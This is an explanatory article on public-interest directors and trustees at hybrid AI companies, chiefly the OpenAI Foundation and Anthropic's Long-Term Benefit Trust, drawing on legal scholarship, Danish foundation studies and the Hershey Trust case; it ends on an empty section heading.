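# Directors who represent the public interest in hybrid AI companies

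## Hybrid AI companies and the directors meant to represent the public

A hybrid company takes money from profit-seeking investors, while its legal form or charter commits it to a public purpose. The best-known hybrids in artificial intelligence are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both give certain people the job of protecting everyone outside the company, a group that includes all of humanity under each firm's stated mission. Some of these people are public-interest directors, meaning board members whose seat or duty exists to protect outsiders. Others are trustees, who choose directors but need not sit on the board. Several legal scholars argue that these people are weak because of how the companies are designed, not because of who holds the positions.

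### What a board does and whom it answers to

A board of directors oversees a corporation. It picks and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the company often pays directors partly in stock.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which require them to use their power for the benefit of the people they act for. These are a duty of care (to decide attentively and on proper information) and a duty of loyalty (not to put private interests first). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that in a typical corporation directors owe these duties to the shareholders, who try to enforce them through votes and lawsuits. When Anthropic announced its own unusual structure in 2023, it argued that whatever the law permits directors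 to consider, the main pressures on them all favor stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this push comes from the law. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, say that under Delaware law financial returns should come first when safety and profit conflict. But they say courts still leave safety-minded managers a good deal of room, because the "business judgment rule" keeps judges from second-guessing decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, goes further and thinks the fear of shareholder lawsuits is largely overstated, since a director can usually defend caution as good for the company's long-term value. If Weiss is right, the people who hold the votes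 are a bigger threat to a cautious board than judges are.

### Why AI founders wanted a different kind of board

Anthropic's argument for special governance starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the terms of their contracts with a company, but the general public has no contract and so no way to charge for the risks it bears. Anthropic expected AI to have enormous externalities, good and bad, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology.

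McDonnell and Rozenshtein add reasons to doubt that regulators alone would be enough. Regulators know less than the firms do, the industry may capture them, and developers can work in another country. A government in an arms race may not want to restrain the technology at all.

Anthropic said that most of its decisions served both safety and profit, but that it wanted extra protection for rare, extreme cases. In its example, this protection would give a company's leaders good reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks when they might otherwise put being first to market above everything else.

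An older theory led to the same conclusion. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the mechanism. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by making it dirty. Each shareholder has so few votes that one decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, so even those who would prefer the company to stay clean feel little responsibility and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves. The defenses that Hart and Zingales suggest all move power away from dispersed shareholders and toward the board or a controlling owner, and OpenAI and Anthropic both built versions of this defense.

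In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) break the founders' reasoning into three beliefs: that the firm should serve society as well as its investors and staff, that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do this, and that people accountable only to themselves can. Most criticism of public-interest directors targets the third belief.

### The legal building blocks

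A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation whose directors have a wider duty. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a PBC's directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Investors buy shares and collect profits as usual. They also elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise, which is the form's main weakness. Anthropic itself wrote that PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein go further, arguing that a company could use the public purpose as a pretext and that the PBC form would do little to hinder it.

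Control by a nonprofit changes who holds the power in a company. A nonprofit corporation can control a business that has investors, but the nonprofit itself has no shareholders and may not hand its profits to private individuals. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Nonprofit boards are typically self-perpetuating, meaning the sitting directors choose their successors.

This arrangement has precedents. Foundations own many companies in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find these firms perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social performance, but it is also favorable. Fried and Reiter doubt that the comparison applies to hybrid AI companies. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, has outside investors, but its foundation's mission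 is close to what those investors want. Bosch and Patagonia have owners with a mission and no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it. The European record is therefore of little use in judging a body that may have to ask investors to give up a great deal of money.

In an ordinary trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to a trustee, who manages it for particular beneficiaries, and they can sue if the trustee misbehaves. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries. If a company gives such a trust a special class of shares with the right to elect directors, the trustees can control some or all of the board without any claim on profits. Since there are no beneficiaries to enforce the trust's terms, someone else has to have that power.

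### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that hoped to fund itself through donations. These fell short, and in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary in which investors and employees could hold stakes with limited returns. The cap for investors was as high as 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization, and in November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that, according to Weiss, would have moved control of the business from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm. A public letter whose signers included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it. The restructuring completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation,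 OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, did not object, on the understanding that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at about 26 percent, or roughly $130 billion.

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC. Its 2021 investment documents included an early version of its trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which it reworked over the next two years. The resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust of 2023 is a purpose trust that shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its power over board seats grew in stages, and by the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, the trust could elect and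 remove a majority of the directors. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leadership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when a fifth seat was empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that, Anthropic (2026) reported, raised about $93.5 billion before costs. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the new pressure for profits as a test of the company's founding commitment.

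### How public-interest directors differ from other outsiders on a board

Large companies have long had independent directors, who don't work at the company and have no close ties to its managers. Independence removes a conflict of interest, but shareholders still elect these directors, and the directors still owe their duty to them. If a single owner controls the vote, an independent director who annoys that owner may not be re-elected the next year.

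Employee directors do serve someone else, the workers who choose them, much as the members of a credit union choose its board. Sepe's *Intruders in the Boardroom* uses the wider term "constituency director" for anyone whom a particular sponsor places on a board. Sepe counts preferred shareholders, creditors, unions and even the federal government among these sponsors. A union can brief its director before a meeting, object if the rest of the board ignores the director, and send a replacement if the director stops defending its interests.

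A public-interest director is also meant to serve people other than the shareholders and is supposed to have no financial stake in the outcome, but is not chosen by an outside group. Weiss calls these directors "alignment stewards". Fried and Reiter call them "guardians", and also "agents without principals", because an agent acts for a principal and these directors have no principal who can instruct or remove them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein made much the same observation about both companies in 2024, when in their view only the controlling body's own members controlled it. They saw a possible advantage in this, since people whom no investor can remove may find it easier to focus on the long term.

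### The "hybrid governance trap"

In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) reject the hybrid form entirely. They worry mainly about the integrity of the knowledge that AI firms produce, whereas Anthropic's founders had catastrophes in mind. Levine-Schnur and Ofir treat language models as public infrastructure because people now rely on them for legal research, medical advice and teaching. Knowledge is a public good in the economist's sense, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to shut people out. Societies have usually relied on universities, research institutes and libraries to produce it, under rules that stop private owners from taking the surplus.

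They compare three ways of organizing an AI firm. A for-profit company grows easily, but the quality of the knowledge it produces may degrade. A nonprofit stays closer to its mission but struggles to raise capital. A hybrid, they argue, suffers from "dual incoherence" because it has the limitations of both forms and the strengths of neither. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary applies this argument to OpenAI. According to the summary, the nonprofit side lacks transparent governance, an enforceable mission, and a board independent of commercial interests, while the for-profit side escapes the usual discipline of hostile takeovers and clear duties to investors.

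The same summary uses the phrase "fiduciary fragmentation" for what happens inside the boardroom. Fried and Reiter quote the article's statement that public-interest directors "typically lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, rendering their influence largely symbolic." These directors also have few organizational resources. People closer to the investors control strategy, daily operations and the budget, even though they may be formally subordinate to the public-interest directors.

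Part of this argument goes too far, because hybrids clearly have the great strength of the for-profit form, which is raising capital. Anthropic's public offering and accompanying private share sale raised about $119.5 billion before costs. It is still doubtful whether hybrids have the nonprofit's strength, which is fidelity to the mission. The point about shareholder backing also needs qualifying. Anthropic described its trust as "a different kind of stockholder", and the directors whom the trust elects do have that stockholder's backing. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. But the companies don't turn to either body for their next round of funding, and the argument about leverage depends mostly on who provides that funding.

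Levine-Schnur and Ofir rely mainly on Altman's quick return, which they take as proof that markets and staff have more power than a nonprofit board. Fried and Reiter, however, think the same few days show that the directors were powerful enough to nearly destroy the company.

The structures being criticized are also poorly matched to the worry about knowledge. Anthropic expects its trust to concentrate on extreme, long-range events, so the trust might do well at stopping a dangerous release and still do nothing about a slow decline in the accuracy of medical answers. Levine-Schnur and Ofir want lawmakers either to make nonprofit commitments truly binding or to regulate these companies as profit-seeking firms. They admire the example of Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center built as public infrastructure.

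### Three claims inside the word "symbolic"

The charge that these directors are symbolic contains three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Public-interest directors have no constituency, meaning no identifiable group can choose them, instruct them, support them in a fight and remove them if they fail. Shareholders and unions are such groups, but humanity is not. It is less clear how this affects directors' behavior. A director without such a group may give in too easily, as Levine-Schnur and Ofir expect. The same director may also go too far in pursuing a private idea of the mission, as Fried and Reiter fear.

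Another claim is that a duty to the public is worth little if hardly any outsiders have standing, the legal right to enforce it in court. This problem could arise even if the directors had a loyal constituency, and a legislature could fix it without giving the public a vote.

The last claim is about resource dependence, the influence that comes from supplying something the company cannot do without, such as money, computing power or skilled staff. Weiss argues that even stewards whose interests match society's perfectly might yield to this pressure if the company would otherwise fail. Elections and lawsuits would not remove it. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. Those shares carry no votes except where the law requires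 them, so whatever influence the buyers have over Anthropic must come from something other than voting.

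## Why the public cannot act as a constituency for these directors

Scholars worried about boards that answer to no one long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, mostly because charities have such boards. They suspected that representatives do a worse job when the people they represent cannot watch or replace them. To judge whether this applies to AI companies, it helps to first consider what a constituency does for its representative in an ordinary case.

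### What a constituency gives its representative

When a union places a director on a manufacturer's board, it gives the director a mandate, meaning a shared idea of what to fight for, such as jobs and pay. If the managers propose closing a plant, the director can ask the union what its members would accept in return.

Union members also supply information. Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, who decide what goes into the board papers. If the managers describe a plant's machines as obsolete, people who work there can tell the director that the company replaced half of them last year.

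Support matters most when the rest of the board disagrees with the director. The other directors can safely ignore a lone dissenter, but not one whose union might strike. Because the union can remove its director or choose someone else next time, the director must consider before each vote how to defend it afterward.

None of this works well in isolation. A union needs to know about the board's decisions to judge whether to replace its director, and without the power of removal it could only complain.

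### How shareholders, employees and humanity compare

Shareholders give their directors a clear mandate, since nearly all shareholders want a financial return, even if they disagree about how soon. They are less good at monitoring the directors. In *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, Easterbrook describes the view, made famous by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means in the 1930s, that when thousands of people own a company, they all stay passive because each rightly thinks that one investor's effort will achieve little.

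But shareholders can overcome this problem, because a fund or a rival company can buy enough shares, and the votes that come with them, to make close monitoring worthwhile. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, note that a large shareholder is more likely than a small one to have a financial reason to watch the managers and, if necessary, force them to change course. Nobody can buy up humanity's interest in safe AI in the same way.

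Employees know the company at first hand and can strike or resign. They would give directors a less uniform mandate, because an engineer with a large stock grant and a contractor on an hourly wage may want different things. They can remove directors only where the law or the company lets them elect some, and even then they may not elect any. Danish law lets employees of a foundation-controlled company elect a third of the foundation's board, but *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) found that employees had done so at only 21 percent of the foundations whose boards it examined.

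Humanity does badly on every count. Its members disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, and many of the people with the most at stake have not been born. Outsiders cannot see unreleased models or most internal tests. Some members of the public do organize, as the signers of the letter against OpenAI's 2024 restructuring plan did. But the signers were self-selected, and they had to ask two attorneys general to act because they had no power to act themselves. In the 1970s, American reformers who wanted "public directors" on corporate boards faced the same difficulty.

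| | Mandate | Information | Support in a conflict | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Clear: a financial return | Accounts and share price, though few study them closely | Strong when a few investors hold many shares | By vote, or by selling to a bidder |
| Employees | Fairly clear, with divisions between groups | First-hand | Strong: they can strike or resign | Only where they elect directors |
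| Humanity | None that anyone could establish | Very little before a release | Petitions and public criticism | None |

The public usually gets around these problems by electing a government. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a government choose its directors, so the public cannot choose them that way either.

### Agents without principals

Economists describe the difficulty as a principal-agent problem. Agents usually know more about the work than the principals they act for, and they have interests of their own. The resulting losses and the cost of preventing them are together called agency costs. A principal can reduce them by monitoring the agent, paying for good results, or dismissing the agent for bad ones. These methods all require a principal who knows what they want and can act on it.

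Klick and Sitkoff explain that trust law traditionally requires a private trust to have an identifiable beneficiary, so that someone has a financial reason to make the trustee fulfill its duties. Charitable trusts are an exception because they serve a purpose, such as education. Even a child who gets a free place at a school is legally only a channel through which the charity benefits the public. Klick and Sitkoff borrow a question from the law professor Evelyn Brody, who asked which principal the law could rely on to watch over an entity with no owners and no definite beneficiaries.

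The phrase "agents without principals," which Fried and Reiter now apply to AI companies, comes from the title of an article by Brody (1996), who used it to make a different point. Brody argued that nonprofits and businesses had come to behave alike because both depend on outside resources, imitate their peers and tolerate some waste. Shareholders in most businesses had long since lost effective control to the managers. On this view, nonprofit managers have by law the same freedom that business managers have in practice.

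If Brody is right, critics of public-interest directors should not compare them with the directors of an ideal company whose shareholders are always alert. Still, even passive shareholders can vote when a company does badly enough and can accept a takeover bid at any time, while humanity has no vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board, however bad performance gets.

### Why a company cannot pay directors for benefiting humanity

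Fried and Reiter think a hybrid AI company with no principal to supervise its directors cannot use incentives instead, because the goal of benefiting society is open-ended in a way that profit is not. An accountant can calculate profit, and a company can make directors care about it by paying them in stock. Paying public-interest directors in stock would only give them the same interests as investors.

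Other measures don't work much better, because each can improve without making the public safer. A bonus for having few safety incidents would encourage people not to report them. A bonus for each delayed release would reward directors for holding back harmless models. Counting safety tests would produce more tests, whether or not anyone acted on the results.

Finding a good number would not solve the whole problem. Suppose an AI company has finished a model that is unusually good at biology. Tests suggest that it could help a skilled amateur make a dangerous pathogen, though the testers disagree about how much. One public-interest director wants to hold the model back for six months while engineers improve its safeguards, arguing that humanity should not bear such a risk for the sake of a product launch. Another wants to release it now, arguing that it will speed up work on vaccines, that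 a less careful competitor will release something similar within weeks, and that the company needs the revenue to continue its safety research. Both directors sincerely argue that their choice would benefit humanity.

When two public-interest directors disagree about the mission, a board vote can settle what the company will do, but not which of them has been faithful to the mission. In an ordinary company, the two could compare profit forecasts, and the shareholders could later judge them by the results. A union director could ask the union's members, but public-interest directors have no equivalent group to ask.

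Later events may not help either. If the company releases the model and nothing terrible happens, the danger may have been small, or the company may have been lucky. If it waits, nobody will see the attack that the delay prevented or know which patients an earlier vaccine would have saved. So no one would know which director deserved a bonus or should be replaced. Under OpenAI's charter, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but both directors could say they were already doing so.

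Yosifon, in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, finds a similar freedom in the PBC form. Directors of an ordinary corporation have wide legal discretion over how to pursue profit but none over whether to pursue it. PBC directors also have discretion over the purpose, because they must "balance" different interests, which requires ethical judgment rather than calculation. Yosifon imagines an AI company with an environmental purpose whose board accepts calamitous local damage from generating the power to train a model, because it expects the finished AI to do the environment more good. Yosifon warns against assuming that boards with this much freedom will be gentler than ordinary ones, since they may take bolder risks.

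### Two masters, or the ones who elect and pay

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two leading defenders of the view that companies should be run for their shareholders, argued that a manager who serves two masters answers to neither. Managers who must look after both investors and the local community can explain low profits by saying they were protecting the community, and can answer the community's complaints by pointing to their duties to investors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these excuses are true, so the managers gain freedom from both groups.

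Easterbrook and Fischel preferred to limit the harm companies do to outsiders by changing the prices companies face, as a pollution tax does, and leaving their internal structure alone. This works only if a government can work out the right price and impose it. Anthropic's founders thought the law lagged behind AI, so they could not simply accept this advice. The argument about accountability is still a problem for them, because directors who may weigh profit against the mission can defend almost any decision by appealing to one or the other.

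In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita drew attention to directors' own incentives. As Fried and Reiter summarize their case, directors favor the investors who appoint them, and their pay often depends on the share price, which gives them another reason to do so. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its trust.

This is a strong argument against relying on ordinary directors to protect the public, and it helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic gave other bodies the power to choose most or all of their directors. But it also shows that this change alone gives directors no reason to favor the public, although it removes one reason to favor investors.

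### Danish boards that do well without electors

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen call it striking that many successful companies have long been under the complete control of self-perpetuating boards. These companies' success suggests that directors don't need someone to elect them and pay them by results. Hansmann and Thomsen's 2013 study tried to explain why such companies do well.

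Danish foundation directors have very weak financial incentives. They receive fixed pay, which averaged about $13,600 a year at the largest foundations, roughly a third of the average at listed companies. About a tenth are unpaid. Yet from 2003 to 2008 the foundation-owned companies earned an average return on equity of 11.1 percent, against 12.7 percent for listed Danish companies. The gap was not statistically significant, and the foundation-owned companies' results varied less.

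Hansmann and Thomsen then compared 113 foundation-owned companies with one another. They suspected that the best foundation boards would be those that stood somewhat apart from the company, and they called this "managerial distance." Each company got one point for each of these features:

- no more than two people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's
- outsiders own part of the company
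- the company's shares trade on the stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation has a different address from the company
- the foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose

After allowing for size, debt, industry and year, they found that each extra point was associated with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given the average return of 5.1 percent. Board separation mattered most. The most profitable companies shared a few directors with their foundation, but these made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. This suggests that a foundation needs some inside knowledge of the company without being too close to it.

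Profitable companies might find it easier to adopt these features, so Hansmann and Thomsen checked which came first. A company's distance score in 1998 predicted its profits in 2003–2008, but its profits in 1998 did not predict its later score. They also found a likely mechanism, which is that the boards of high-distance companies held chief executives to account, a job people usually expect shareholders to do. Each extra point on the distance score nearly doubled the odds that a company would change its chief executive in a given year, and at high-distance companies poor results made a change more likely.

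Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes foundation directors into "virtual owners," who see the company much as profit-seeking outside owners would. The directors may also identify with the foundation and take its goals as their own. The study is good evidence that people can oversee a company competently without being elected, dismissed or paid by results. It is less useful for designing an AI company, because it measured success by profit and the charitable-purpose feature had the least explanatory power of the six. When Hansmann and Thomsen left out every company with outside owners, the effect of distance became small and statistically insignificant. The benefit may therefore depend partly on having outside investors, which would weaken the study as an argument for protecting a board from them.

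OpenAI would also score poorly on the feature that mattered most. In April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors were due to sit on the board of the company it controls. This overlap might help them understand the technology, but it means they would largely be supervising themselves.

Other research on the Danish foundations gives a better idea of what insulation might offer a company with a long-term mission. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and score higher on an index of long-term behavior. They also replace managers less often, which could reflect either patience or a reluctance to confront poor performance. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project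 behind the paper. Foundations have an obvious interest in the findings, although that doesn't make the findings wrong.

Hwang and Lund (2026) offer a broader explanation in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Drawing on behavioral economics and research on organizations, they argue that a shared purpose can replace shareholder control and monitoring. They count Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise," their term for a business controlled by a nonprofit or a similar body with a self-perpetuating board. Their theory answers the charge that directors will be lazy or selfish unless someone watches them. It doesn't help much with the two directors arguing over the biology model, who are both committed to the purpose but disagree about what it requires.

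### What happened when the Hershey Trust tried to sell

The best-known American case makes self-perpetuating boards look worse. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of the Hershey Company to a charitable trust that funds a boarding school for poor children. By the time of Klick and Sitkoff's study, the trust held about 30 percent of the company's shares but more than 75 percent of the votes. More than half of the trust's $8.8 billion was invested in the company, so a bad decade for the chocolate business could hurt the school.

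In July 2002 the press reported that the trustees planned to sell. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. Residents and workers in the town of Hershey protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Michael Fisher, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because it might eliminate local jobs. A judge blocked it temporarily. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. After ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, and the shares fell to $65.

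Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which compares a share's actual price movement with the movement expected from the market on the same days. They found that news of the sale raised Hershey's value by more than 25 percent beyond what the market explained, and that the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 percent. They estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth and cost the trust itself about $850 million. They reason that competent trustees with a controlling vote would already have made the company's managers run it well, so news of a sale should not have raised the price so much.

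This inference is open to question, because a bidder may offer a high price for a well-run company if the two businesses fit together or if the bidder is too optimistic. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees gave up money that would have gone to the school, whatever the reason for the high price. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study covers one decision at one company, and that its own charts show Hershey easily beating both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the surrounding four years. It is also unclear how much the children lost, since the trust's income had always exceeded the school's running costs and the judge thought the sale was not necessary to meet any need the trust could foresee.

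The townspeople had no formal role, but they knew what they wanted and had an ally in the attorney general's office, which helped them move a board that has no electors. The trust's chairman received death threats and lived with an armed guard. Two months after the vote, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had wanted to continue with the sale. Their four replacements came from central Pennsylvania. The roughly 1,700 children who attended the school had no say, and a court later refused to let its alumni association sue the trust. Capital Research Center quotes the court as saying that the trust had never provided for a "shadow board" of graduates.

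The town acted as the trust's constituency, although Milton Hershey had set up the trust for the children. The two sides disagreed about who "the public" was. Fisher's office argued that the public at large was the true beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not harm the local community. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its particular purpose, and that this trust's deed named only the school's interest. If the mission were to benefit all of humanity, organized groups would find it much easier to present their own interests as the public's.

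### Which part of the argument survives

Fried and Reiter object to the European comparison because those foundations want much the same thing as investors, and this objection applies to Hershey too. The Hershey trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would violate it by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes research in hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The foundation pays for all three with money from the company. Fried and Reiter use Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg's distinction between companies that a nonprofit controls for income and companies that it controls to shape what they do. Hershey and Novo Nordisk are in the first group, but OpenAI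 is not, because carrying out its mission may mean giving up a profitable product.

This objection is mostly right, although the contrast with OpenAI is incomplete. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in the company, so when profits rise, the Foundation's directors have more money for causes they favor. The Foundation resembles its Danish counterparts in this respect. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, so its trustees have less reason to favor profit, but the experience of Hershey and Novo Nordisk is also less relevant to them.

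The Danish evidence is strong enough to reject the general claim that directors need electors or performance pay to do a good job. It shows that unelected people on modest fixed salaries can supervise large companies about as well as investors do when everyone can see whether the companies are succeeding. The companies' boards can compare this year's return with last year's or a competitor's and replace the chief executive if it keeps falling, but a director charged with benefiting humanity has no comparable figure.

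McDonnell and Rozenshtein list three ways an insulated board could fail its mission: self-dealing, incompetence and a misguided view of what the mission requires. Auditors can catch some self-dealing, and other directors may notice a colleague who doesn't read the board papers. A misguided director is the hardest to deal with, because they may be honest and diligent but still wrong about whether to release a model. Shareholders or a union could replace a director whose judgment they no longer trusted, without having to prove that it was bad. The public cannot, so it depends on whoever chose the director to judge well and to admit a mistake.

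## Who appoints, removes and overrides the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the directors of the OpenAI Foundation choose the company's entire board. At Anthropic, a trust with five seats chooses four of the seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a vote that the founders control. Outsiders don't elect the Foundation's directors or Anthropic's trustees, so it matters who else can refuse their choices, reverse them or take away their power to choose.

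### The OpenAI Foundation's hold on the company

The Foundation's self-perpetuating board gets its power over the company from a special class of shares, which OpenAI calls Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), while the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the operating company, and can also remove them. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the shares.

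These terms protect the company well against outsiders, because a bidder could buy every share the Foundation doesn't own and still be unable to appoint a director. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, counts the appointment and removal powers among the provisions that should keep the company faithful to its mission.

OpenAI's terms offer less protection against directors who gradually come to prefer growth, because the Foundation's board and the company's board overlap heavily. Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, counted seven of the Foundation's eight directors on the company's board in early 2026.

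Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But Aprill added that because so many directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer. If the other members stayed the same, Christiano's arrival changed the share of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board from seven of eight to seven of nine.

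### Whether OpenAI's other shareholders can remove directors

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for removal. Holders of two-thirds of the OpenAI shares that the Foundation doesn't own also appear able to remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, which would be two people on a seven-member board.

The shareholdings in October 2025 show how hard this would be. The Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If votes follow equity, a removal needs two-thirds of the 74 percent held outside the Foundation, or about 49.3 percent of the company. Microsoft could therefore block any removal by itself, because all the other investors and employees together held only 47 percent. To remove anyone, Microsoft would need the support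 of holders of another 22.3 percent.

Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent in November 2026. At that level, Microsoft can block a removal if it owns more than a third of the remaining 74 percent, or about 24.7 percent of the company. Microsoft's 27 percent is not far above that, so it could lose its veto if OpenAI sold enough new shares to others. If the sale diluted the Foundation and Microsoft equally, Microsoft would lose its veto once the new shares made up about 6.5 percent of the enlarged company.

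Even if investors removed directors, the Foundation would appoint the replacements. Investors could embarrass the Foundation and disrupt the board's work, but they could not install a friendlier director without changing the arrangement itself. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

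### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can intervene more directly. Under the memorandum, it can require changes to the company's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Stokel-Walker describes the usual process under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's power works as a veto on that decision, so if its members do nothing, it stands.

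In the earlier example of a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen, the committee could hold the model back for six months even if the chief executive sided with the testers who thought the risk was small. Its members would need to learn in time that the testers disagreed, and they would mostly depend on the company's staff to tell them. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether this happened because, as Aprill points out, the companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

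Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus (the document a company must give investors before selling them shares) rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or setting strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

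The trust gets advance notice of some actions. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before, for example, transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) thinks the notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors if it disliked the plan. To stop a release, the trustees would also have to work through the directors, by persuading or replacing them.

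### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. The committee can object, but the trustees make the final choice. Terms last one year, and the trustees can renew them any number of times.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms but decide on renewals themselves, so a trustee whom the public distrusts can stay for decades, while one who annoys two or three colleagues could be gone within a year. Anthropic's founders also helped to select the first trustees. Frazier, who called the reliance on five people's character "a gamble of sorts," thinks the founders' role could help preserve the mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence.

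A trustee's independence could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic tries to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Cuéllar's move does not prove that this affected his conduct as a trustee.

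### When the trust used its power to elect directors

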